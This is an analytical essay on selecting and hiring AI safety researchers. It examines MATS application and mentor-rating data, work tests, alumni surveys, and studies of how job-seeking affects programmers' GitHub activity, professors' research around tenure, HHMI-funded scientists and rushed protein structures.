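Simple statistics suggest that extra readers could help a good deal. In 2021 the average scores from the two NeurIPS committees had a correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. If the committees' errors are independent, the reliability of the average of k committees' scores is

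k × 0.59 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.59)

This gives 0.74 for two committees and 0.81 for three. An employer could get some of the same benefit by having three people score a work test separately before they discuss it. One hiring manager is probably less reliable than a committee, whose score already averages several reviewers, so the employer would start from a lower figure.

The formula also assumes that readers don't make the same mistakes. Three researchers from one team may all overrate work that resembles their own, and their scores would then agree closely but be no better a guide to who is a good researcher.

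## What fellowship records show about past output, later performance and jobs

A researcher's record might help an employer predict their performance, even though reviewers often disagree about individual pieces of research. Fellowships are well placed to check this because they keep people's applications and then observe the work of those they accept for months. The most detailed evidence is an unsigned analysis of MATS's records, dated 10 May 2026, which links applications from several cohorts to mentors' ratings, later publications and an alumni survey.

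The analysis appears on a website separate from MATS's, and MATS doesn't seem to have published or endorsed a version of it. Most of its comparisons between applications and later performance cover fewer than 100 fellows. Its commentary contradicts its tables in several places, and some remarks look as if the analyst wrote them before seeing the results. The tables are probably more reliable, but outsiders can't check them against the data.

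### Which applicants mentors chose

MATS used judgement to set the weights in its scoring formula for experimental research. In summer 2026, mentors ranked the applicants they wanted from those who had passed this screen. *Are the composite weights right?* worked out which weights would have best matched the mentors' rankings.

| Part of the score | MATS's weight | Best-fitting weight |
|---|---|---|
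| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | 50% | 57% |
| Machine learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

The best-fitting weights are rough, since mentors ranked only 65 of the 480 applicants in this sample. The weight for machine learning engineering came out negative, and the analyst replaced it with zero. The negative weight doesn't show that mentors dislike engineers, because most people in the sample had already passed a stage that rewarded engineering, and the engineering grades probably overlap.

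The analyst tried other discounts for less relevant research, but none fitted the mentors' rankings noticeably better than MATS's. Mentors seem to favour people whose past research resembles their own, but the rankings can't show whether those people make better fellows.

The analyst measured how well the score predicted the rankings using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports an AUC of 0.82 among all applicants for experimental research, but only 0.68 among those who reached the mentors.

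Part of the drop comes from range restriction, which weakens a correlation when only people who already scored well are observed. Their scores are more similar, so it is harder to tell them apart. But the 0.82 is also inflated, because MATS had used the score to decide which applicants the mentors saw, and mentors could not rank the others.

The table in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* shows that mentors ranked 32 of the 173 people in the bottom three tenths. Those 32 were about a quarter of everyone the mentors ranked. The analyst nevertheless recommends rejecting anyone in roughly the bottom third of those who now reach the mentors, on the grounds that mentors almost never choose them. Some of the 32 probably came through side routes, such as one mentor's separate selection process, but a strict cut-off would still have removed people whom mentors wanted after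 a closer look.

MATS also ran applicants' answers through Pangram, an AI-text detector. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 37% of applicants had at least one answer that Pangram rated as very likely AI-written. One question asked applicants to explain which AI risks they would prioritise. Mentors ranked 5.1% of the people whose explanation looked AI-written, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation looked human. The analyst calls this an implicit penalty, but the first group may simply have been weaker applicants.

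Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 7% to 12% of applicants' writing samples, compared with a third to a half of the answers written for particular research tracks. Fewer than 400 people submitted samples, but the gap gives mentors some reason to trust existing writing more than application answers.

### How fellows did once they arrived

Mentors' ratings are the closest thing in these records to a measure of performance. Mentors score each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* averages the four scores and compares the result with what MATS knew when the fellows applied. For all three cohorts, that included a coding test, education and a count of relevant skills at different levels. For the last two, it also included reviewers' scores for publication record, research independence,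 technical execution and motivation.

The results use R², the share of the variation in ratings that a model accounts for. At 0%, the model does no better than guessing the average rating for everyone, and at 100% it matches every rating exactly.

| Cohort | Fellows | Reported R² | R² expected from chance | R² adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0, winter 2024–25 | 57 | 8% | 9% | about 0% |
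| 8.0, summer 2025 | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| 9.0, winter 2026 | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

Chance produces some R² because the model chooses whatever weights best match the ratings it has seen, including accidental patterns that wouldn't recur in another cohort. This is called overfitting. If none of the inputs has anything to do with performance, the average result is

R² from chance = number of inputs / (number of fellows − 1)

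The analyst doesn't give the number of inputs, but the description suggests five for the first cohort and nine for the other two. With five inputs, chance alone would give 5/56, or 9%, for the first cohort, slightly more than the analyst found. A result as high as the winter 2026 cohort's would occur by chance about one time in ten, and one as high as the summer 2025 cohort's less than one time in 200.

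The summer 2025 applications almost certainly contained some information about later ratings, and the winter 2026 ones probably did too. Both cohorts had scores from reviewers who had read the applications. The first cohort had no such scores, which may be why its result was so poor. However, no single input was a strong predictor in every cohort, and the R² figures don't show how much the publication record contributed by itself.

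The analyst concludes that applications explain at most about 25% of the variation. That doesn't match the reported 34% and 26%, but it is about right after adjusting for chance. A model with an R² of 23% can still be useful, since it would pick the higher-rated of two random fellows about 66% of the time. With an R² of 12%, it would do so about 61% of the time.

Range restriction affects these figures too, because only people whom MATS admits get ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that application scores and performance have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants, and that the standard deviation of fellows' scores is half that of the whole pool. The correlation among fellows would be about 0.28, and R² would fall from 25% to 8%. Application scores could therefore help MATS choose among applicants even if R² among fellows is low.

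The coding test shows another way that selection can mislead. Applicants in these three cohorts took a commercial test from CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test predicted admission with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but its correlations with mentors' ratings of fellows were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. With about 200 fellows in total, a strong positive relationship between test scores and ratings is very unlikely among the people MATS admitted.

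Coding skill might still matter. Applicants with poor coding scores probably got in only if something else, such as their research, was impressive. If fellows with low coding scores tend to be better researchers, their research ability could make up for their weaker coding in the ratings and hide the benefits of coding skill. Similarly, if a programme admits people without papers only when they are exceptional in other ways, papers could look useless among its fellows even if they help identify strong applicants.

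The analyst recommended dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. MATS still gives a three-to-five-hour coding assessment to winter 2027 applicants who reach that stage of the experimental track.

### What the ratings measure

Mentors rate fellows on four qualities, and a fellow who scores well on one usually scores well on the rest. In *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in scores, when the figure would be closer to 25% if the four scores were unrelated. This may be a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score, or the same fellows may really be better at everything. Either way, employers who ask mentors to rate departing fellows separately on independence, speed and research taste may get much the same score for all three.

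It is also unclear from the ratings whether fellows are improving. In *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, someone at MATS writes that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores have consistently risen. But the average ratings in *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* changed little over the four cohorts up to winter 2026, at 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. Mentors may have become harder to impress as fellows got better, or the two accounts may rest on different data.

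MATS also has reviewers score the research plans that fellows write during the programme. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these scores correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts) and hardly at all with whether fellows later published. Reviewers, who read one document, seem to reach quite different views from mentors, who watch the fellow for months. Some of this difference may be because the scoring rules changed between cohorts, and a fellow can write a good plan but execute it badly.

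References might also give mentors information about applicants, and employers say they value them more than papers. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that in summer 2026, mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. Many applicants with such a referee had presumably worked in the field already, so the reference itself may explain little of the gap.

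Only the winter 2026 cohort has records of both referee types and mentor ratings. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* finds that mentors rated the 32 fellows with a referee at a safety organisation 0.33 points higher than the other 54, a gap that could easily be chance. Adding whether a fellow had such a referee to the reviewers' scores did not raise the R², although adding a random number would raise it by about 1.5 percentage points on average. Mentors rated fellows with a referee from academic machine learning 0.49 points lower than those without one.

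This doesn't refute what employers say about references, because the data show only where referees worked, not what they wrote or how well the mentors knew them.

### Whether earlier papers predict later ones

*Do application features predict post-program publications?* used application data to predict whether fellows in four cohorts published after the programme, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78. In the two cohorts where reviewers had scored applicants' publication records, that score contributed most to the predictions.

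But overfitting could explain nearly all of these AUCs. A rough calculation, again assuming five or nine inputs, suggests that random inputs would give AUCs of about 0.7 to 0.9 in samples this small. The sample included only 21 fellows from one cohort, and nine random inputs could usually separate them better than the analyst's model did. The importance of earlier publications in both cohorts is more convincing than the AUCs, but someone would have to fit a model to one cohort and test it on another to confirm it.

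Differences in publication rates between cohorts are also weak evidence of the fellows' quality. About 94% of one 2024 group had at least one publication, compared with 14% of the winter 2026 cohort, which had only about six months to publish.

Studies of doctors have larger samples. *Publication Trends and Their Relationship With Academic Success Among Dermatology Residents* followed about 300 American doctors who finished their specialist training between 2013 and 2015. The number of papers they published before training correlated at 0.35 with the number they published during it, but at only 0.19 with the number they published afterwards, so output before training accounted for about 4% of the variation in output after it. Those who went into academic medicine had published more on average than those who went into private practice.

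Papers were worse at predicting careers in *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025), a study of Americans who trained as both doctors and scientists. Brass and colleagues used machine learning to predict which of 255 graduates of two universities would end up in a workplace suited to their training, such as a university, a government agency or a drug company, and which would go into private practice, consulting or similar work. The predictions didn't improve when they added the number of papers from each person's PhD, the number as first author and the journals' impact factors, which reflect how often other papers cite those journals.

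The wider group of graduates from the two universities averaged 5.4 papers each, including 2.2 as first author. The difference between four papers and seven may matter much less than the difference between none and one, which is what most newcomers to AI safety care about. Where graduates work is also a poor measure of their ability, because a talented researcher may prefer treating patients. Range restriction applies here too, because all of them had been admitted to the programmes.

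The dermatology results are easier to reconcile with the MATS ones. People who have published before are somewhat more likely to publish again, perhaps because they know how to write a paper and have co-authors who expect one. A publication record is therefore of some use to an employer who wants more papers, but it is less useful for judging whether someone will choose the right question, which none of these studies measured.

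### Work tests

METR and Apollo Research rely heavily on tests they set themselves, and MATS has begun testing research taste. In summer 2026, MATS had 393 applicants assess a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that this exercise predicted mentors' rankings with an AUC of 0.63, almost the same as the 0.62 for MATS's main score among the same applicants. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the top band and 12% of those in the bottom band.

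The test and the main score were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so they may measure different things. *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the test's two parts, so its scores aren't just noise. Mentors had seen the test results, which may have led them to rank people highly. Nobody had rated the cohort's performance at the time of the analysis, so it is too early to say whether people who did well on the test made better fellows.

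MATS flagged 24 test-takers for misusing AI. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the top band's 64.4, yet mentors ranked only three of them. If MATS hadn't caught them, their scores would have made them look like some of the strongest applicants. Employers who set take-home tests have the same problem and may not catch everyone who misuses AI.

In this small sample, a separate policy writing test predicted which applicants mentors ranked no better than chance. Among the 82 people who took it, ranked and unranked applicants had the same average score, 3.2, although the commentary describes the ranked applicants as scoring visibly higher.

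Anthropic and OpenAI jointly gave some applicants a five-hour research engineering task, designed independently of MATS. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between task results and MATS's score among the 87 people who finished. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so the correlation for the whole pool is probably higher. Still, an employer choosing among these finalists would have learned almost nothing from MATS's score about how they did on the task.

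Research on other jobs gives a better idea of what work tests can do. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined decades of studies comparing hiring methods with later job performance. They found that earlier researchers, in correcting for range restriction, had often enlarged the correlations too much. As *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* explains, this correction needs the spread of scores among all applicants, which few studies report, so researchers have had to extrapolate. If hired workers' scores vary half as much as applicants', the correction roughly doubles the correlation.

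*New study providing updated validity estimates*, a summary by the recruitment firm Master-HR, reports that the estimated correlation between work sample tests and job performance fell from 0.54 to 0.33. The estimate for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions, fell less, from 0.51 to 0.42. The estimate for job knowledge tests was 0.40. A correlation of 0.33 corresponds to about 11% of the variation in performance, and 0.42 to about 18%.

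These averages don't support treating a work test as better evidence than a careful interview. But the usefulness of structured interviews varied about twice as much from study to study as that of work tests, so a badly run interview could easily be worse than a work test. In a follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett's team urges employers to consider this variation as well as the average. None of the averages is specific to AI safety research, and many of the studies were done before applicants could ask an AI to do the test.

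### What alumni say helped them get hired

Alumni can describe how they got their jobs, but they can't know what would have happened without the fellowship. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. According to an unsigned analysis of the survey, the ways alumni most often thought the programme had helped were better research or technical skill (32 mentions), a stronger resume (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21).

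*Where do MATS alumni go?* ranks connections and credentials above skill in its commentary, but skill is narrowly first in its table. The commentary makes more sense if readers add the mentions of the resume and the reference, which total 51, though many people may have chosen both. Alumni also find it hard to separate skill from credentials when looking back, since the same project provides both.

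An earlier survey shows a similar order. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 responded, 46% of those contacted. Asked how the programme had helped in job applications, 49% mentioned skills and 38% mentioned "legible career capital". By then, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post. One alumnus said a workshop paper and the skills behind it had led directly to a job. Another thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in an engineering job.

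The 2025 figures suggest that people can get a job before they have a paper. In the latest group, only six of the 18 respondents (33%) reported a publication since MATS, but 17 (94%) reported working for an AI safety employer. If both figures are right, at least 11 of them had safety jobs without having published since joining. A draft, a mentor's recommendation or an earlier paper might have been enough to get them hired.

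But the employment figure is hard to believe. The same table lists all 18 as working at leading AI companies, while in the commentary the share working for safety employers is much lower, ranging from 50% to more than 80% across cohorts. A low publication rate was to be expected, because the group had only just finished the main programme when the survey went out, and some may have been on extensions. People with jobs were probably also more willing to reply. MATS currently reports that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in the field.

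Mentors' forecasts are better evidence that people who can write a strong paper may still be unable to get a job. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked mentors what their fellows could achieve within a year. They thought 77% could write a paper for a top conference but only 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team. In their opinion, therefore, at least 36% of the fellows could write such a paper but not get an offer. Fellows named their publication record and funding as the two biggest remaining obstacles to a career, but they may have overestimated how much another paper would help.

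In Christopher Clay's dataset of more than 600 fellowship alumni, compiled from public profiles, only 12% had done another fellowship first, so newcomers evidently don't need one fellowship to get into the next. At MATS, 15% had done another fellowship before and 7% did one afterwards, compared with 10% and 20% at ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge. Some ERA fellows may have done another because the first credential wasn't enough to get a job, though others may just have wanted more training. The dataset includes people who were still on their fellowships, so the share who go on to another will rise.

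### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

These figures don't show how much a fellowship improves anyone's chances of a job. MATS picks people who were likely to do well anyway, and 30% of the alumni in its 2024 survey said they would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* that people this motivated would probably have entered the field regardless. She checked what 17 programmes had published about their results. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

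As a remedy, she proposes comparing applicants just above the acceptance line with those just below it. If the two groups were nearly equal when they applied, a later difference is mostly an effect of the fellowship. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and researchers have used it to study early-career grants.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75% of a programme's fellows work in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 25% of all the people it turned down. The programme might be tempted to claim the whole 50-point difference. But if the figures near the line are 60% for those who just got in and 45% for those who just missed, the fellowship raised the chances of people near the line by

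60% − 45% = 15 percentage points

The method works only if the ranking of applicants near the cutoff is close to arbitrary, and some evidence suggests that it is. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later rated them again. The average rating hardly moved, but individual ratings typically shifted by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out strongest were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

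This comparison is difficult because fellowships are small. A study would need about 170 people on each side of the admission cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference, and more if it adjusted for their scores. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, so a study would need roughly three rounds of that size or pooled data from several programmes. MATS mentors also choose their own fellows, so there are many cutoffs instead of one. Some applicants who narrowly miss out join another fellowship, so the study would partly compare MATS with its competitors.

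Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that the programme mainly tries to get strong people into the field sooner, including some who would have arrived eventually. A study could account for this by measuring how long each person took to find a first job. Kidd also worried that assigning places by lottery would waste the time of mentors, who volunteer and want to choose their own fellows. Thomas-Walters's design avoids that problem by using decisions programmes have already made.

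Other commenters pointed out that a few outstanding fellows may produce most of a programme's benefit, and that these fellows are far above the selection cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that they are also the most likely to have succeeded without help. She may be right that they would have found jobs anyway, but a good mentor could still have changed what they worked on.

Even a perfect study of this kind would measure the combined effect of the fellowship's training, contacts, references and name. To separate the credential from the training, researchers could give both groups the same work test and have someone mark it without knowing who had been a fellow. If fellows got more interviews but did no better on the test, employers would be responding to the name or the contacts more than to any skill the test could detect. A programme could also give some of the people who just missed out a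 certificate saying they had met its standard. If they then got more interviews than similar people without a certificate, the credential would have helped them without the training.

The same approach would work for papers. Conferences keep reviewers' scores for the papers they reject, so researchers could follow newcomers whose first paper was either narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected. The two groups' research would be of about the same quality, but only one group could list an acceptance when applying for jobs.

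## How job-seeking changes public work in software and academic science

To find out whether the prospect of a job changes people's work, researchers have to compare people's work when they want a job with their work when they don't, or with that of similar people under less pressure. Nobody has done this in AI safety, but economists and others have done it for programmers and academic scientists.

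Career pressure could lead people to do more public work, choose different topics, or do each piece less carefully. These effects can occur separately. A newcomer who publishes a careful replication only to get a job adds to the field's research without taking anything away. If she gives up a question she thinks is important and builds a benchmark instead, her topic changes, though the benchmark may be very good. If she skips a check to meet an application deadline, the quality of her work falls even though she hasn't changed topics.

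### Programmers before a job move

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, keeps a dated record of every public commit, which is a saved change to a project. In *Career Concerns As Public Good*, Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024) used these records to follow 22,896 people who moved to a different city once between 2015 and 2021. About a third of them also changed employer around the time of the move. The rest serve as the comparison group, because they had the same disruption of moving but no new employer to impress. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck counted commits to projects with a single contributor, because employers can credit those entirely to the candidate.

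In the 15 months before the move, job movers made about 12% more solo commits than expected from the comparison group. The gap was widest, at up to 24.5%, 10 to 14 months before the move, when people were probably preparing to apply. It shrank to 6–10% shortly before the move. Afterwards, job movers made about 8% fewer solo commits than before their search, perhaps because they no longer needed to impress anyone or because a new job takes up time.

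The increase is small in absolute terms. The median job mover made 72 solo commits in a little over six years, or about one a month, so 12% more over 15 months is roughly two extra commits, though some people must have made far more. If programmers change jobs every three years, the extra work would be about 5% of open-source activity (11.8% × 15/36).

The size of the estimated increase depends on the method. An earlier version of *Career Concerns As Public Good* put it at about 16%, and the later version gives 22% without adjusting for how long each person had used GitHub. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck also chose a 15-month search period after seeing when activity was high.

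The main threat to Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck's conclusion is that people choose when to change jobs. Someone bored at work may have more energy for side projects, and someone who wants to move into data engineering may build things to learn it. The researchers found no increase in coursework projects, but this test would miss people who learn by building something of their own. The two groups followed similar trends outside the search period, which is reassuring. But the sample of job movers includes only people who updated their employer on GitHub, who may be the most inclined to use the site for their careers.

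### Whether programmers changed what they built

Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck found the largest increases in web development and data engineering, and the smallest in low-level programming, which deals closely with the hardware. The increase in the 30 best-paid programming languages on a pay list was 1.6 times the increase in the list's other languages and 2.2 times the increase in unlisted languages. Most of the extra work went into projects that no other user had bookmarked ("starred") or copied to build on. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck conclude that job-seekers shift towards work that employers value and other programmers find less useful.

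That comes close to measuring distortion directly, but the evidence that the kind of work changed is weaker than the evidence that the amount increased. The method measures how much each kind of work added to the total, so a common kind tends to show a larger increase even if the mix stays the same. A programmer who makes ten web commits for every low-level one, and then does 10% more of both, will add mostly web commits. The comparison of starred and unstarred projects has a similar problem. The median programmer's solo projects already had almost no stars, so someone who did more of everything would add mostly to projects without stars.

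Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck suggest that many of the unstarred projects are websites that display earlier work, which visitors can find useful without starring the code. But when they sorted projects by description instead of programming language, they found the largest increase in coding projects and only a small one in websites. About a quarter of projects had a description, so neither way of sorting is very reliable.

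A more convincing change is that job movers mainly started their own projects rather than team projects. The AI safety equivalent would be writing a first-author paper instead of improving someone else's tool. That might be a poor use of time in a field that needs shared tools.

The increase was about 16% for people who moved abroad for a job and 10% for those who stayed in the same country. It was only about 2% for people hired by five big technology companies, possibly because they already had strong credentials. *Self-Employment as a Career Investment* (Lukyanov, Popov and Lashkery, 2026) reaches a related conclusion in a theoretical model, where a public record is worth most to people of intermediate ability, but for a different reason. The ablest workers prefer to stay independent, so they have no use for a record that employers can see. The applicants with most reason to adapt their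 work may therefore be those with a realistic but uncertain chance of being hired.

### Professors before and after tenure

American professors usually spend several years on probation before their university either gives them a permanent job, called tenure, or lets them go. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015, and compares each professor's publications in the five years before tenure with those in the five years after.

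Publication rates rose steeply during probation and typically peaked in the year before tenure. They then stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. The timing of this turning point closely matched the timing of tenure, whether professors got it 6 or 14 years after their doctorate. People from similar doctoral programmes who went to work in Europe or in US government laboratories had no such turning point.

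Professors' publication rates also became more alike as tenure approached and spread out again afterwards. One would expect this if many of them were aiming at the same standard, as applicants do in the signalling models.

After tenure, about two thirds of professors took up at least one new topic within five years, and about a third dropped an old one. Their papers also drew on more unusual combinations of earlier research. These results fit the idea that people avoid risky topics until they have a secure job. But novelty rose gradually, with no clear break at tenure, and most researchers would probably take up something new over five years even without tenure. Tripodi and colleagues describe the results as correlational.

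The share of papers that were among the 5% most cited in their subfield and year fell after tenure. Riskier research doesn't seem to fully explain the fall, because papers on new topics did better than later papers on old ones. Part of the fall may come from how the sample was selected. Everyone in it got tenure, and universities award tenure partly for successful papers, so the years before tenure were probably unusually good for many of these professors. Some decline would then follow even if nobody changed how they worked.

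### Funding that tolerates failure

Some funders try to reduce the pressure on scientists who don't yet have tenure or a long record. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds biologists for five years at a time, usually renews the funding at least once, and lets them switch projects. The standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project, and is hard to renew after a failure.

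*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared changes in the work of HHMI scientists with changes in the work of NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious early-career prizes. It gave more weight to prizewinners who had most resembled the HHMI group beforehand. According to a news story reposted in the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), the HHMI group consisted of 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995, and the researchers tracked their work through 2006.

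HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The keywords on their papers were more novel and changed more after their appointment. They also published 35% more "flops", papers cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign that these scientists were taking bigger risks. The large increase in top papers and the change in keywords are better evidence of this, because someone who publishes 39% more papers would have about 39% more flops even if their failure rate stayed the same.

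The main alternative explanation is that HHMI chooses people it expects to do well. An appointment also brings money and prestige, which can attract better students and more citations. Azoulay and colleagues tried to account for these factors but couldn't rule them all out, so tolerance of failure may explain only part of the investigators' success.

Under less short-term pressure, HHMI scientists had more top papers, while tenured professors had fewer. One possible reason is that HHMI still rewards long-term success. Its first review is lenient, but the second depends much more on results. Scientists also publish 29 papers on average in their first five years but submit only their five best for renewal, so they gain little from a long list.

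Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." An AI safety employer that gives credit for null results would therefore need to convince applicants of this before they choose their projects. Hiring someone because of their work on a failed project, and saying so publicly, might be more convincing than a line in a job advert.

### Rushed protein structures

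Neither citations nor stars measure how carefully someone did the work. A careless paper on a popular topic can collect many citations, especially if its author is well known. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, avoided this problem by studying structural biology. Researchers in that field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, which has objective measures of how detailed the data are and how well each model fits them.

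Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 protein structures. They used facts known before each project started, such as the organism the protein came from, to predict how often other papers would cite the result, and they treated this prediction as a measure of the protein's importance. Rival teams were racing to solve about 10% of proteins at the 90th percentile of importance, compared with 6% at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished the more important structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations when Hill and Stein compared only projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing important proteins can't fully explain it.

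Important proteins might simply be harder to solve, but adjusting for their size reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose task was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less reason to race. The quality of their structures also fell as importance rose, but less steeply. This difference implies that competition lowered the quality of the important structures by about 0.4 standard deviations. The estimate is right only if important proteins were harder to the same extent for the mapping groups and the other scientists, but the mapping groups generally worked on smaller, simpler proteins.

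Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined that they had promising early results. Those told that a rival was probably working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely expected to take 17. The first group's score for planned checks was 3.4% lower overall, and 5% to 10% lower for repeating key experiments and running extra ones. As the multitask model predicts, they planned less of the work that readers can't easily see. Scientists in other fields mostly gave similar answers, but only about 8% of the nearly 100,000 people contacted completed the survey, and respondents may be reluctant to admit to cutting corners.

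Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, usually from scratch. Hill and Stein put the cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Redoing a rushed experiment on a language model is usually much cheaper than growing a new protein crystal, provided the code is public and someone notices the mistake.

These scientists were competing to publish first, which differs from competing for a job. Losing a race also does less harm than one might think. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that beaten teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish. iSchools, an association of university departments that study information, reports that they were nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal, and that structural biologists in a survey of 877 overestimated both the risk of coming second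 and the harm it would do. Newcomers to AI safety could similarly overestimate how much one more paper would help them, and rush to finish it for little benefit.

### What carries over to AI safety

The settings differ in how long people have to produce something and in who judges it.

| Group | Time available | Who judges the work |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers changing jobs | About 15 months of preparation | Recruiters and engineers |
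| Professors seeking tenure | Several years | Specialists and the university |
| HHMI scientists | Five years, usually renewed | Senior scientists, from five papers |
| Structural biologists | About 1.7 years from data to deposit | Journal reviewers |
| AI safety fellows | Usually two to four months | A mentor, then employers |

Fellowships may push people towards safe questions more strongly than tenure does, because a fellow who learns in the eighth week of twelve that an idea doesn't work probably has no time to try another, while a professor who learns this in the second year still does. Extensions help, but MATS expects a strong project before it grants one, whereas HHMI scientists can pass their first review with little to show.

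A short project should also do less damage if the researcher moves on to a better question after three months, but not everyone does. Nearly all the professors Tripodi and colleagues followed were still working on at least one of their old topics after tenure. A newcomer who builds a benchmark to get hired may gain a reputation, collaborators and code that make another benchmark the easiest next project.

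Trying to impress judges is less likely to lead people away from good research when the judges can recognise it. A software recruiter may notice little more than a programming language and a tidy web page. An AI safety mentor often works on the same problem as the applicant and can ask why they chose that question, which is a good reason to expect less distortion than in software. However, Baig and colleagues found that safety researchers agreed on research proposals little more often than chance, and at MATS a language model reads the applications before any mentor does. Applicants who can't predict what an expert will like may choose topics that are obviously in fashion.

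AI safety fellowships also select people quickly and often. Someone who fails to get into one can apply to others within months, while a professor usually gets one decision on tenure. Having more chances makes a failed project matter less. But each deadline favours work that an applicant can finish by then. Someone who hears about a fellowship six weeks before it closes has time for little more than a forum post or a small replication.

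Hill and Stein's results should apply best where researchers agree on which projects matter, lose something by coming second, and improve their work by spending longer on it. Parts of AI safety fit this description, such as testing the latest models for deception. Many people can see that this testing is needed, a similar paper from another group makes one's own look less original, and extra weeks allow for more controls. Theoretical work fits less well, because people disagree about which questions are promising and another month may bring no new idea.

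Many candidates care about making AI safer, which should make them less willing to give up valuable research for a line on a CV. But it may also make them want the job more, because they expect to do far more good once they have it. In the earlier example, the software engineer built the benchmark only if the job was worth enough to her. If caring about AI safety doubled the value she placed on both the research and the job, she would make the same choice as before. She would be less willing to give up the research only if caring raised its value to her by a larger proportion than it raised the value of the job.

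Other differences suggest a larger effect in AI safety than in software. Many programmers write open-source code on the side, while a newcomer to AI safety may spend an entire three-month project on work meant to impress employers. Newcomers seldom have the credentials that perhaps made extra coding unnecessary for people hired by big technology companies. Many would also have to move abroad, like the programmers whose solo work increased most.

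Some newcomers would do no research at all if they didn't want a job in the field. They aren't giving up a better project, so their work is mostly a gain, unless they would have learned more by spending the time on something else. AI safety researchers report pressure to produce legible work, but their reports can't show what they would have done without that pressure.

Newcomers working alone have the most freedom to change their topic to please employers. Fellows often choose from projects that a mentor has proposed, so their topics depend more on the mentor's judgement than on their own desire to get hired. But fellows still decide how carefully to check their results before the fellowship ends.

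## The dispute over whether credential-seeking distorts AI safety research

Several people who train or hire AI safety researchers think newcomers do worse research because they need jobs. Others think the effect is small, or that the critics have blamed the wrong cause. Both sides argue mostly from what they have seen themselves, such as posters at a showcase, conversations with fellows and a handful of papers. To judge the effect, both sides have to guess what research fellows would have done if they hadn't needed jobs.

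### A mentor who wanted fellows to think

The most direct complaint comes from a MATS mentor, apparently Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI. In a LessWrong discussion in late 2025, the mentor wrote that even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking carefully, legible projects help the fellows' careers most. The mentor added that a large majority of the projects at the latest MATS poster showcase had looked like "shallow" investigations.

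The point about careers is hard to dispute, since a fellow who ends twelve weeks with better judgement and a page of notes has little to show an employer. The posters are weaker evidence, because the mentor had only skimmed them and conceded that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months. Fellows with guaranteed jobs might have produced much the same posters under that deadline. A fairer test would compare job-seeking fellows with fellows on leave from a secure job.

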